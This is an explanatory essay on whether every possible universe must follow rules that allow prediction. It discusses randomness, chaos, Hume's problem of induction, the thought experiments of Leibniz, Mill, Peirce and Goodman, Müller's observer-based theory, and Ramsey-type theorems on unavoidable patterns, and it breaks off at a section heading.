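# Is every possible universe describable by rules? Patterns, chaos, chance and the limits of prediction

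## The claim and its terms

Physicists describe the universe with laws, general statements from which they can work out what will happen next. Whether a universe has to have such laws is an old question in philosophy. Many people think it is impossible to imagine a universe in which events follow no rule and nobody could predict anything. They point out that even coin tosses show a pattern, since about half land heads, and conclude that a reasoner could predict something in any universe. Gottfried Leibniz and Charles Sanders Peirce used imagined worlds to defend earlier, related views. The question has since spread into probability theory, the theory of algorithms and the physics of chaos, and mathematicians have answered some parts of it exactly.

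### The popular argument

The argument is common in informal discussion. *Why does the universe have rules?* (2020), a philosophy forum thread started by the user Benj96, contains two versions. One contributor held that anyone who looks hard enough will find a pattern at some level of description. Another argued that even "complete chance" must end in regularity, because repeated tosses of a coin tend towards an even split of heads and tails. A commenter on *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*, a 2018 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gave a more careful statistical version. Suppose a universe is only a string of symbols, and every string of that length is equally likely. The string that comes up may look like a mess, but "every string is equally likely" is a short and orderly description of the set-up, and the commenter considered probabilistic laws to be laws.

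In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Every universe contains some pattern, if only a statistical one.
2. Anyone who knows a pattern can state it as a rule.
3. Anyone who has a rule can use it to predict.
4. So prediction is possible in every universe.

Step 2 is harmless. The difficulty is that "pattern" in step 1 can mean any regularity in what has already happened, while step 3 needs a regularity that will continue. Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, come out 1001101101. Tosses 1, 4, 7 and 10 all landed heads, and tosses 3, 6 and 9 all landed tails. These patterns are real, and anyone can write them as rules. Someone who uses them to predict tails on toss 12 and heads on toss 13 has a one in four chance of being right about both, the same as someone who guesses.

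In *Chaos Makes the Multiverse Unnecessary* (Nautilus, 2017), the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky argued that the universe mostly lacks structure and that scientists act like a sieve, keeping the phenomena they can predict. For instance, they classify the general textures and heights of clouds but ignore the exact shape of any one cloud. Yanofsky admitted that the phenomena that do obey known laws, such as those of particle physics, seem to generate all the rest, including elections, which is a problem for his view. The sieve comparison is still a fair warning about step 1, because finding many patterns when looking for them does not show that patterns run through everything.

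### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the argument's appeal comes from four separate claims that are easy to confuse. In each, a *record* is a universe's history, simplified to a sequence of 0s and 1s.

- (a) Every record contains some pattern.
- (b) Every record has a rule that produces it.
- (c) Every record has a statistical description.
- (d) Some reasoner inside the universe can find whatever patterns, rules or statistics there are, and use them to predict.

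The ten tosses above contain patterns, as claim (a) requires. Claim (b) is much stronger, since it requires a fixed set of instructions that yields every entry, including future ones. Claim (c) requires only stable frequencies or probabilities, but a sequence could fail to meet even this requirement, because its share of 1s could in principle drift for ever.

Claim (d) could fail even if the other three were true. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a short computation might produce a random universe with nothing like a law of nature inside it. Laws might then exist from the outside without anyone inside being able to observe them. Cryptographers work with a milder case, pseudorandom sequences. A short program generates them, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart from truly random ones, as Eagle explains in *Probability and Randomness*. These sequences have both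 a pattern and a rule, but a reasoner with ordinary computing power can use neither. The words "some reasoner" are also ambiguous. They may mean that for each universe there is a reasoner who would do well in it, perhaps only by happening to have the right expectations, or that the same reasoner would do well in all universes, which would be far more remarkable.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

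### Universes as sequences of 0s and 1s

To prove anything about "every possible universe", we first have to define a possible universe. Real universes are far too complicated to list, so mathematicians and philosophers often work with a sequence of outcomes of only two kinds. *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds* (Calude and Svozil, 2019) models a world as one infinite binary sequence, or equivalently one real number, and requires everything in that world to be part of the sequence, including observers and the objects they measure. "Every possible universe" then means every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, a set that mathematicians call the Cantor space.

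Using only two symbols loses little generality, because a longer alphabet can always be encoded in binary, as text is in a computer. The infinite length matters more. Long-run frequencies require a long sequence, and a rule has to cover symbols that are still to come, although any actual reasoner will have seen only a finite beginning.

Reducing a universe to a sequence leaves out space and events that happen side by side, and it keeps smoothly varying quantities only in rounded form. Calude and Svozil suggest that richer properties could build up in levels on top of the sequence, but this is more a hope than a construction. A sequence also lists only what happened, not the causes or what else could have happened. In most of the mathematics, the predictor reads the sequence from outside, without effort and without disturbing it, whereas a real reasoner has to be made of something. One contributor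 to the forum thread doubted that a universe without rules could sustain life at all, since life needs some stability to persist. In that case claim (d) would fail there because no one would exist to do the reasoning. Calude and Svozil, who put observers inside the sequence, say that how such a world would seem to them needs more study.

These omissions affect some results more than others. If a single sequence defeats prediction and counts as a possible universe, the popular argument is wrong, however much richer other universes may be. A positive result about all sequences applies directly only to the stream of observations that one observer records in binary, and extending it to a whole universe requires further argument.

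Two records will serve as examples. One is the alternating record, 010101 and so on without end, and the other is a long run of fair coin tosses.

### Rules, determinism and chaos

A *rule* is a finite set of instructions, an algorithm, that either produces a record or correctly limits how it can continue. "Write 0, write 1, and repeat" produces the alternating record. For an example of a limiting rule, take a record that begins 0110101110 and in which one 0 never directly follows another. Someone who knows this can forecast with certainty after every 0 and has no help at all after a 1. (Limiting rules also lie behind a technical sense of "lawful sequence", which belongs with the proofs about frequencies.)

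A process is *deterministic* if its exact present state fixes its future. Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this by imagining an intelligence that knows the position and velocity of every atom and computes the whole future and past from Newton's equations. According to The Information Philosopher, a website on the history of these debates, he intended a contrast with human minds, which are finite and will always remain infinitely far from such knowledge. Readers often take his example instead as a claim about what people can predict. Predictability depends on what somebody can work out, so a deterministic process may still be unpredictable.

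A process is *indeterministic* if two systems in exactly the same state can go on to do different things. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains clearly, comes from quantum mechanics. Physicists can prepare particles in the same state of spin along one axis and then measure their spin along a perpendicular axis. Each of the two possible results has a probability of one half, and on the orthodox view no prior difference between the particles accounts for which result appears. Defenders of one rival view, the many-worlds interpretation, try to do without basic chance.

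Indeterminism does not always come with probabilities. Norton's *Induction without Probabilities* gives an example from Newtonian physics, in which a mass sits at rest on the top of an idealized dome. Newton's theory allows the mass to start moving at any moment and in any direction, without any disturbance, and assigns no probabilities to the moment or the direction. Indeterminism alone therefore does not establish claim (c), that every record has a statistical description.

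"Chaos" in everyday speech means disorder, and that is how Yanofsky and the forum contributors use the word. In mathematics, *chaos* is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos gives the example of a butterfly in Argentina whose flapping wings could cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, there would be no tornado. Both worlds obey the same laws, and in both the present fixes the future. But nobody measures a starting state perfectly, so forecasts of a chaotic system are useful only for a limited time. Definitions vary somewhat, and Filomeno's, in *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, requires only that nearby starting points move apart, at any speed.

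### Random processes and random-looking records

Eagle distinguishes two uses of the word "random", and the popular argument depends on both. A random process involves genuine chance, while a random product is a disorderly series of outcomes, whatever produced it. If a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, the process is random but the product is orderly. The chance of those hundred heads is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, the same as the chance of any particular disorderly sequence of a hundred tosses, or of the first hundred entries of the alternating record. A fair coin could therefore match the alternating record for any number of tosses, although it almost certainly will not match it for long.

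The opposite case is more common. To draw a random sample of people's incomes, a researcher might choose everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. That choice involves no chance, but if birth minutes are unrelated to income, the sample will be as haphazard as one picked by a lottery machine.

Filomeno models a universe without governing laws as a random process in which the state at each moment is independent of the state at every other, as with successive coin tosses. This is a natural model, but coin tossing already has fixed probabilities. Filomeno and Eagle cite the same page of a 1986 book by the philosopher John Earman but take different ideas from it. Filomeno takes a random process to be one "without guidance of laws", while the sentence Eagle quotes is about a process that follows probabilistic laws. Tossing a fair coin is such a process, but a universe with no laws at all, not even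 probabilistic ones, would not be. People who treat coin tossing as the worst possible disorder, and then observe that even coin tosses have stable frequencies, have assumed claim (c) instead of arguing for it.

### The next event and the long run

A *statistical description* gives how often outcomes occur in the long run, or the probability of each next outcome. The alternating record shows how much these two can differ. Half its entries are 1s in the long run, the same as for the coin. Yet anyone who knows the rule can predict every entry, while no method of predicting fair tosses is right more than half the time on average.

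A person watching the coin can, however, say a great deal about totals. In *n* independent tosses, the share of heads typically misses one half by about 1/(2√*n*), so the error shrinks as the run grows. Out of a thousand tosses, between 469 and 531 will land heads about 95% of the time. Out of a million, the range is roughly 499,000 to 501,000, within a tenth of a percentage point of an even split. This precision doesn't help a gambler who bets at even money on the next toss. Similarly, the research group AI Impacts observes that it may be possible to predict the statistics of chaotic motion but not exactly what will happen.

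High accuracy can also be misleading. Eagle describes a record that has a 1 whenever two fair dice land double six and a 0 otherwise. Someone who always bets on 0 will be right on average 35 times in 36 but will never predict a double six.

Philosophers disagree about whether a single event can have a probability apart from a long run of similar events. Richard von Mises, who identified probability with long-run frequency, restricted the concept to events that repeat or to large collections of similar things. David Lewis thought it obvious that a coin about to be tossed has some chance of landing heads, whether or not there are any other coins. The dispute matters for a universe as a whole because its history happens only once.

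### Hume's problem

David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) asked what justifies the step from "this has always happened" to "this will happen next". Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. The step presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure logic cannot establish this, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Hume could imagine, for example, something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Arguing from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume accepted that people make these inferences all the time, and attributed them to habit. Some philosophers have replied that logic might still show the expected outcome to be probable, though not certain; others defend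 induction only as a means to particular ends. The logical gap is easy to see in a record, since a million entries that alternate strictly between 0 and 1 could begin a record that keeps alternating or one that contains only 1s from the next entry onwards.

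## Thought experiments about worlds without order

Hume's problem arises even in a world that has behaved regularly so far. Philosophers have also tried to imagine worlds that were never regular, partly to find out whether anyone can. Leibniz thought no one could.

### Leibniz's points on a page

Leibniz, in *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), argued that nothing absolutely irregular ever happens, and that nobody can tell a consistent story in which it does. He held that if someone scatters points haphazardly on a page, a single formula will generate a line through all of them in the order the person drew them. He added that the same holds for a line that is straight in some places and circular in others, and for the outline of anyone's face. He concluded that the world would have been regular however God had made it.

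For any finite number of points, there is a formula that fits them all, as the ten coin tosses 1001101101 illustrate. If *n* is the number of the toss, the formula (*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/2 gives the first four entries, 1, 0, 0, 1. For the fifth toss it gives 3, which is not a possible entry, but the actual toss was a 1. Subtracting (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)/12 corrects the fifth value without changing the first four. The new formula then gives −4 for the sixth toss, which was a 0. Another correction fixes that but gives 4 for the seventh, which was a 1. Continuing in this way produces a formula that fits all ten tosses but does not help predict the eleventh.

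If some formula fits every possible arrangement of points, we learn nothing about a particular arrangement from the fact that a formula fits it. A forecaster needs a rule that excludes some possibilities. Leibniz partly conceded this, remarking that people see whatever fits a very complex rule as irregular. He therefore had a loose standard of order, which any formula meets, and a stricter one that requires a fairly simple formula. A formula for ten arbitrary tosses generally needs about ten adjustable numbers, so it is no shorter than the list of tosses. Mathematicians later found exact ways to measure a rule's complexity. *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* adds the practical requirement that a model counts as a law only if an observer can reuse it in similar but slightly different circumstances, and the formula for one person's face can't be reused that way.

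Leibniz did not claim that people could use his universal order to make predictions. Strickland explains in *Discourse on Metaphysics*, a commentary with the same title as Leibniz's essay, that Leibniz separated the general order, which God knows and we do not, from "subordinate maxims", the natural laws that physicists describe. A miracle breaks only a subordinate maxim, so God could set aside every known law of physics tomorrow and the world would still be perfectly regular in Leibniz's sense. Leibniz's argument also covers only finitely many points, so it leaves open whether an endless record always has a finite rule.

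### Mill's region without laws

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that anyone used to abstract thinking could easily imagine events following one another at random, without any fixed law, in some remote region of the stars. He was answering philosophers who held that people believe in universal causation by instinct, and that the belief therefore needs no proof. Mill replied that belief is not proof, and that not everyone had held this belief, since even Aristotle counted chance and spontaneity among the agents in nature. He thought people learn the law of causation from experience. He trusted it within the range of human observation and a little way beyond, but thought it idle to guess how probable it was in regions where conditions might be entirely different.

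Mill and Leibniz disagree less than they seem to. Some enormous formula might well list everything that happens in Mill's region, which would give the region Leibniz's kind of order. But events there follow no fixed succession, so that, as Mill put it for a similar case, the past gives no assurance of the future. Leibniz's kind of order would therefore be no use to a forecaster.

Still, being able to picture such a region in outline does not show that the details make sense. In a later piece, *The Triad in Physics*, Peirce asked the reader to imagine an atom whose mass is nothing at one instant, a ton the next and then negative, and which is in one place at one moment and in a dozen at another. He argued that such a thing would not exist. He also held that events and the flow of time depend on regularities, so in complete chaos nothing would exist or happen. If Peirce was right, Mill's region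 can be only partly disorderly, because it must still contain things that last and events that come in some order. The records of 0s and 1s also have some order, since their entries arrive one at a time in a fixed sequence and each is one of two symbols. A universe with no order at all may well be impossible, but the popular argument also needs the order to help a reasoner predict what comes next.

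Mill also found something in our own universe that follows no law. Laws describe how things change, but he could find no rule that explained what there was to begin with, or why one substance is more abundant than another and one force acts over a larger region than another.

### Peirce's chance-world

Theologians had long inferred a designer from the orderliness of the world. Archbishop John Tillotson had asked how often a man would have to fling a bag of letters on the ground before they fell into a poem. In *The Order of Nature* (1878, reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic*, 1923), Peirce agreed that ours is not a world of pure chance, but he wanted to know how orderly such a world would be.

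Peirce began by defining a uniformity as a combination of characters (his word for properties) that never occurs. The law "every A is B", for example, means that nothing is A without being B. A world without uniformities must therefore contain every combination. Peirce also held that any two objects differ in at least one character, if only their location, so each combination belongs to exactly one object. Suppose there are just five characters: hard, sweet, fragrant, green and bright. Each is either present or absent, which makes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations and so 32 objects, ranging from one with all five characters to one with none. Peirce remarked that nothing could be more systematic. In his view, letters shaken out of a bag look messy because they are only partly left to chance, as the laws of space still hold and the letters keep their shapes.

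The rule that every combination of characters occurs once gives a complete inventory of this world, but it is little help in inferring one character from others. Sixteen of the objects are hard and eight of those are sweet, so knowing that an object is hard doesn't help predict whether it is sweet. Even knowing four of an object's characters doesn't settle the fifth, because exactly two objects share those four and they differ in the fifth. The rule becomes useful only towards the end, and someone who has examined 31 of the objects can describe the last one with certainty.

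Chance would also not normally produce this arrangement. If somebody tossed a coin for each of the five characters of each of 32 objects, some combinations would turn up several times, and on average about 12 of the 32 would be missing. By Peirce's definition, every missing combination is a uniformity. For instance, if the missing combination were hard, sweet, fragrant, green and not bright, then everything hard, sweet, fragrant and green would be bright. A world made by tossing coins would therefore contain more uniformities than Peirce's chance-world, all of them accidental.

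Peirce next relied on a principle that he credited to the logician Augustus De Morgan, that any group of objects, however arbitrary, has some character in common that nothing else has. For any two objects, everything else in the world has the character of being neither of them. The two objects lack that character, so its negative belongs to them and to nothing else. The same reasoning works for a group of any size. A world of 32 objects contains 2<sup>32</sup> groups, counting the empty one, so it has 4,294,967,296 characters. The description of the chance-world had provided for only 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, because each of the five simple characters could be present, absent or left open. The billions of characters also could not all be independent, because logic alone settles how the groups overlap. Peirce concluded that the idea of a chance-world, as he had formulated it, contains a contradiction.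 He also concluded that if all characters count equally, one world cannot be more orderly than another, because the whole system of characters is a matter of logic.

The same counting makes every pair of objects equally similar. In the world of 32, each pair belongs together to 2<sup>30</sup> groups, a little over a billion, so two peas are no more alike than a pea and a planet. This result depends on counting "belonging to the group made up of this pea and that planet" as a property on the same footing as greenness. Peirce responded by no longer treating all properties equally. He now held that order must be relative to what living beings can perceive and act on. He imagined a world in which none of the uniformities involved characters that matter to us. Nothing there would puzzle us, and nothing we did would have important consequences. We would not think or remember, since memory depends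 on a law of our own organisation. He thought an animal at the vanishing point of intelligence would experience the actual world this way, and that even to a polyp our world is nearly a chance-medley.

This is partly right, because the steady totals of a long run of coin tosses are useful only to someone who cares about totals. But interests only select among the regularities that exist, so a gambler cannot make the next toss predictable by taking an interest in it.

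Peirce himself illustrated how little a guaranteed pattern is worth, using the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. In every case, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and so does the first digit raised to the power of the second. The prime factors of each age, with 1 included, add up to a multiple of 3. None of this is a reason to expect the same of the sixth poet. The first property, for example, belongs to 33 of the 90 two-digit numbers, so a sixth poet would have roughly a one in three chance of sharing it.

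His remedy was to choose the character before looking at the sample. If a researcher first decides to count the poets who lived past sixty, and then draws many poets at random, the proportion in the sample will probably be close to the proportion among all poets. Peirce thought this justified induction without any assumption that nature is uniform. The reasoning works well for beans in a bag, one of his own examples, but it is harder to apply to the future, because a forecaster has only the beginning of a record and cannot draw at random from the whole.

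Peirce applied the same caution to causes. De Morgan's principle holds for any statistic. If half of all births are of boys, for example, it guarantees that some class of births contains only boys. People usually express this by saying that every event has a cause. But nobody would ever find that class if we had no hint where to look and a child's sex might as easily depend on the planets as on anything else. This is another way claim (d), about finding and using patterns, can fail while claim (a) is true.

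### Goodman's grue

Choosing the character in advance does not solve everything, because the chosen character may be a strange one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which grew out of his 1953 London lectures. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* has been green, and therefore also grue. People who extend the green pattern expect the next emerald after *t* to be green, while people who extend the grue pattern expect it to be blue. Both predictions rest on the same observations and continue a pattern that has had no exceptions.

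Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to be like the past. Goodman's example shows that this expectation gives no definite prediction until we specify in what respect the future should be like the past. He told his audience that every word they had heard him say came before the last sentence of the lecture, but that this surely did not lead them to expect the same of every word still to come. "Regularities are where you find them," he wrote, "and you can find them anywhere." The coin-toss formula illustrates the same problem. Adding a suitable multiple of (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) to the original formula leaves the first four entries unchanged and produces any fifth entry we like.

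Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language starts with. Most people feel that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. But suppose a community grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. We would have to mention a time to explain "green" to these people, since it means grue for things examined before *t* and bleen for the rest.

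Goodman's own answer was that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the two conflict, the hypothesis with the established word overrides the other. He concluded that the roots of valid induction lie in our use of language. This is a plausible description of how people choose between patterns, but it gives no reason to think that emeralds will match the predictions we make with our established words. Before *t*, a community that used "grue" would have had an equally good record of predictions. Goodman would not have accepted this as a criticism, because he thought philosophers should stop asking for guarantees that predictions will succeed.

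### Laws as the best summary

Goodman's problem and Leibniz's both suggest that it is easy to find a rule that fits but hard to choose among the rules that do. Leibniz already had a principle for choosing, since he wrote that God chose the order that is simplest in its general rules and richest in phenomena. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had argued that these aims compete, and that God put up with defects such as congenital deformities to keep the laws few and simple. Some scholars read Leibniz as accepting a similar trade-off, but according to Strickland, Leibniz held in the *Discourse* that God maximized both together.

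Philosophers who left God out kept the two criteria. Mill described the regularity of nature as "a tissue of partial regularities, called laws", and asked for the fewest and simplest assumptions from which the whole order of nature would follow. Frank Ramsey developed the idea in the 1920s, and David Lewis gave it its best-known form from 1973 onwards. In this *best-system account*, the candidates are all the true summaries of the world's entire history that are made up of general statements. Some are short but leave out nearly everything, and others are complete but endless. On this account, the laws of nature are the generalisations in the summary that best balances simplicity and strength. Lewis later allowed summaries to contain probabilities, and these summaries are also judged by how probable they make the history that actually occurred.

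The alternating record has an excellent one-line summary. A long run of fair coin tosses has no short summary that gives each entry. A complete list is strong but not simple, and "every entry is 0 or 1" is simple but very weak. A better summary is that each entry is a 1 with probability one half, independently of the others, which is about as informative as a short summary can be. So a world of coin tosses has a probabilistic law on this account. If even the share of 1s in a record varies without any pattern, every summary is either long or nearly empty, and none strikes a good balance between simplicity and strength.

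In 1994, Lewis discussed a related case in which rival summaries are almost equally good. He conceded that the statements in the slightly better one would hardly deserve to be called laws, but he blamed this on unkind nature, not on his account. A defender of the best-system account can therefore admit worlds without laws, as Leibniz could not, because a world can have summaries without having a good one.

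The account also helps less with prediction than one might hope. It treats laws as summaries of everything that happens, including the future, and not as what makes it happen. The best summary of events so far may not belong to the best summary of all events, so the account does not narrow Hume's gap. Lewis also had to deal with Goodman's difficulty. If someone invented a predicate F that applied to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other world, "everything is F" would be an extremely short and strong summary. Lewis excluded it by requiring summaries to use only words for natural properties, such as mass and charge. Philosophers still disagree about whether some properties are natural in this sense.

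### Whether a reasoner could live there

A defender of the popular argument can accept all this and still make a narrower claim. On this view, worlds without usable order may exist, but no reasoner could exist in one, so every reasoner is in a world where prediction works.

Immanuel Kant gave an argument of roughly this kind in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that nobody could experience an objective world unless appearances followed rules. If cinnabar, a red mineral, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, the mind would have no occasion to connect its colour with its weight, and could never form the idea of a single heavy red thing. Peirce summed up Kant's answer in the principle that whatever is universally true is involved in the conditions of experience. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that some rules hold among the things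 we experience, for as long as we experience them. It does not establish which rules hold, so it cannot settle whether emeralds are green or grue.

The forum contributor who doubted that life could persist without stability had a more physical argument in mind. Breathing keeps an animal alive only if air continues to behave as it did a moment ago. People also need beliefs about such regularities to act on them. A chapter of *Nelson Goodman* (2006), a book on Goodman's philosophy, points out that without any such beliefs we would probably all kill ourselves by accident within a couple of days. Reasoning also requires that memory keep what it stores and that the same inference give the same result each time. Even Mill's imagined witness to the end of all order had to be "miraculously kept alive".

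The reasoner may still be unable to predict what it observes. Suppose an engineer builds a learning program and feeds it only bits from a quantum device. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) describes a suitable source, in which a physicist repeatedly measures the spin of a single particle, alternating between two perpendicular axes. The results, written as 1s and 0s, are equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses. However many hypotheses the program tries, none will predict the next bit better than guessing in the long run.

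The program runs on a chip that obeys the laws of physics, so the example describes an orderly universe with a patternless part, not a patternless universe. The order in the hardware does not help the program, however. It observes only the bits, and even if it could learn facts about chips, it could not use them to work out whether the next bit is a 1. The example therefore disproves the claim that every reasoner can predict the particular events it observes. The program could still make statistical predictions, since it could learn that about half the bits are 1s. But nothing in its construction requires the source to have fixed odds, and if the odds drifted unpredictably, the program could not predict even the proportion of 1s.

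The existence of a reasoner is also better evidence of past order than of future order. A creature that has lived for forty years needed breathable air for all of them, but this does not answer Hume's question of whether tomorrow will resemble the past. Even the forty years may be unnecessary. Cosmologists worry about "Boltzmann brains", observers that random thermal fluctuations might assemble, complete with apparent memories, and that would fall apart almost at once. If such observers are possible, a brief accident of order is enough for someone to exist and wonder about the laws of nature. A related idea, that we might inhabit an orderly stretch of an endless random sequence, depends on what such sequences must contain.

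### Müller's observers without a world

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, starts with the observer and assumes no world, rather than asking what sort of world an observer needs. The observer's state is a finite string of 0s and 1s that encodes its memory and present observations, whether conscious or not. A single postulate fixes the chance of each possible next state, based only on the present state. The chances follow *algorithmic probability*, which gives more weight to strings with short descriptions. For example, a string of a million 0s is much more probable than a typical jumble of the same length. These are supposed to be real chances, not the observer's opinions. In one of Müller's examples, an insect walking over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it can't form expectations.

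Müller proves from this postulate that regularities tend to persist. His result covers any property of the state that a program can check in finite time and that never becomes impossible to maintain, such as having at least 90% of the bits be 1s. If the state has had the property at every step so far, the chance that it keeps the property at the next step tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. The chance of an exception shrinks fast enough that its sum over all future steps is finite.

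Müller points out that the grue problem arises here too. The property "the last bit is a 1" agrees up to step *N* with the property "the last bit is a 1 up to step *N*, and a 0 after that", where *N* is some very large number with no short description, and the theorem covers both. He answers that the theorem describes only what happens in the long run, and that a simpler regularity settles down much sooner, so at step *N* the observer should bet on another 1. In *Algorithmic idealism*, a later account of the theory, Müller (2024) similarly concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many of them there are.

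The title "Law without law" is accurate in that the theory starts with no physical laws. The external world, with its simple probabilistic laws, appears only later, as an approximate description of what observers will probably see. But the postulate is itself a law about chances, and it favours order from the beginning. If all continuations were equally likely, an observer who had seen a thousand 1s in a row would have an even chance of seeing a 0 next, and no regularity would ever become stable. With algorithmic probability, the chance of a 0 after *n* 1s falls roughly as 1/*n* for most values of *n*. Müller's theorem therefore supports the idea that experience can be orderly without an orderly external world, but not that order arises out of nothing.

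A shorter version of the paper, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), describes observers who come across regularities by chance, after which the regularities stabilise themselves. It also lists open problems, including how quickly some of the predicted convergence happens. The observers could not use the postulate directly to predict what they will see next, because no algorithm can compute algorithmic probability exactly.

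## Proofs about unavoidable patterns and short descriptions

Thought experiments can suggest that every world contains some order, but they can't measure how much. Mathematicians can measure the order in records of 0s and 1s. They have proved claim (a), that every record contains some pattern, and disproved claim (b), that every record has a rule that produces it.

### Patterns that size forces

Ramsey theory is the study of how large a collection must be before a given pattern has to appear in it. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who also worked on the best-system account of laws. In the standard example, any two of the six people at a party are either acquaintances or strangers. There must then be three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another.

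The proof starts with one guest, Ann. Of the other five, she either knows at least three or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann make a trio of acquaintances. If no two of them do, the three are a trio of strangers. If Ann is instead a stranger to three guests, the same reasoning works with "acquaintances" and "strangers" swapped. Five guests are not enough, because if they sit at a round table and each knows only the two people next to them, there is no trio of either kind.

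Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Six people make 15 pairs, so there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible patterns of acquaintance, and every one contains such a trio. But the theorem does not determine who belongs to the trio, or whether its members know each other or are strangers.

In 1927 the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden published a similar theorem about sequences. For any whole number *k*, every long enough record of 0s and 1s contains *k* equal symbols at equally spaced places. When *k* is three, nine entries are enough. Eight are not, because 00110011 has no three equal symbols at equal spacing. If a ninth entry is added and it is a 0, there are 0s at places 1, 5 and 9. If it is a 1, there are 1s at places 7, 8 and 9. Of the 256 records with eight entries, only five others avoid the pattern: 01100110, 01011010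 and the three records obtained by swapping 0s and 1s. Adding either symbol to any of these also produces the pattern, so all 512 records with nine entries contain it.

The pattern is certain to appear, but this doesn't help predict the ninth entry, because the theorem holds whether that entry is 0 or 1. The theorem also doesn't specify the symbol, the starting place or the spacing. It guarantees only one equally spaced triple of equal symbols, while nine coin tosses contain four on average, because nine places contain 16 equally spaced triples and each has a one in four chance of holding three equal symbols.

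Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that an infinite record of 0s and 1s contains arbitrarily long finite runs of equally spaced places that hold the same symbol, but it does not guarantee a run that goes on for ever. One record with no such endless run consists of one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. For any spacing, the blocks eventually become longer than the spacing, and from then on every block contains at least one of the equally spaced places. Every endless run of equally spaced places therefore holds both symbols, so any regularity of this kind that a forecaster notices in the record will eventually break down.

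### How long a record has to be

The length at which a run becomes unavoidable is called a van der Waerden number. Only seven are known, apart from trivial cases, and Kumthekar, Gasarch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Values and Bounds for Four Color Quadratic Polynomial van der Waerden Numbers*, list them all:

| Equal symbols at equal spacing | Record of two symbols | Record of three symbols | Record of four symbols |
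|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 76 |
| 4 | 35 | 293 | unknown |
| 5 | 178 | unknown | unknown |
| 6 | 1,132 | unknown | unknown |

For the other cases, mathematicians have only upper and lower bounds, which are hugely far apart. Timothy Gowers proved the best known general upper bound in 2001. For three evenly spaced equal symbols in a two-symbol record, where the exact answer is 9, his bound is a tower of exponents with five 2s and a 12 on top.

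The lower bounds matter more to a forecaster, because they limit what the theorem can guarantee. In 1968 Elwyn Berlekamp proved that for every prime number *p*, some record of *p* × 2<sup>*p*</sup> entries avoids *p* + 1 equal symbols at equal spacing. *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers* (Campos, Fox and Schildkraut, 2026) extends essentially the same bound to every run length, using a construction that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found. *Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially* (Fox and Hunter, 2026) proves that for records of three symbols, the length needed to guarantee a run grows faster than any exponential function of the run length. Paul Erdős offered $500 for settling whether the same holds for two symbols, which remains open.

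With *p* = 19, Berlekamp's result gives a record of 9,961,472 entries that doesn't contain 20 equal symbols at equal spacing. The same number of fair coin tosses would usually contain about 40 equal results at equal spacing, so van der Waerden's theorem guarantees less than half of what chance usually produces at this length.

### An imbalance that no record avoids

Erdős also asked, in the 1930s, whether a record could stay balanced at every spacing at once. To test a spacing *d*, we read the entries at places *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, and track the difference between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. In the alternating record 010101..., the difference never exceeds one if we read every entry, but it grows without limit if we read every second entry, because those are all 1s.

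Twelve entries are enough to force a difference of two. Suppose the difference never exceeds one. Then, at any spacing, the first and second entries read must be opposites, as must the third and fourth, and so on. Say place 1 holds a 1. Then place 2 holds a 0 and, at spacing 2, place 4 holds a 1. Place 3 is the opposite of place 4, so it holds a 0. At spacing 3, place 6 holds a 1, and at spacing 6, place 12 holds a 0. Place 5 is the opposite of place 6, so it holds a 0. At spacing 5, place 10 holds a 1, so place 9 holds a 0. But at spacing 3, places 9 and 12 are the third and fourth entries read, and both hold 0s, which contradicts the assumption. If place 1 holds a 0, the same argument works with the symbols swapped.

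In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to show that a record can keep the difference at two or less for at most 1,160 entries. Terence Tao proved in 2015 that in every infinite record the difference somewhere exceeds any fixed limit. Again, the guarantee is weak, because in some carefully built records the difference grows only as fast as the logarithm of the length, while in *n* coin tosses it is typically around √*n*. Tao's theorem also doesn't show which spacing will give a large difference, or whether the surplus will be of 0s or of 1s.

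### Correlations in large databases

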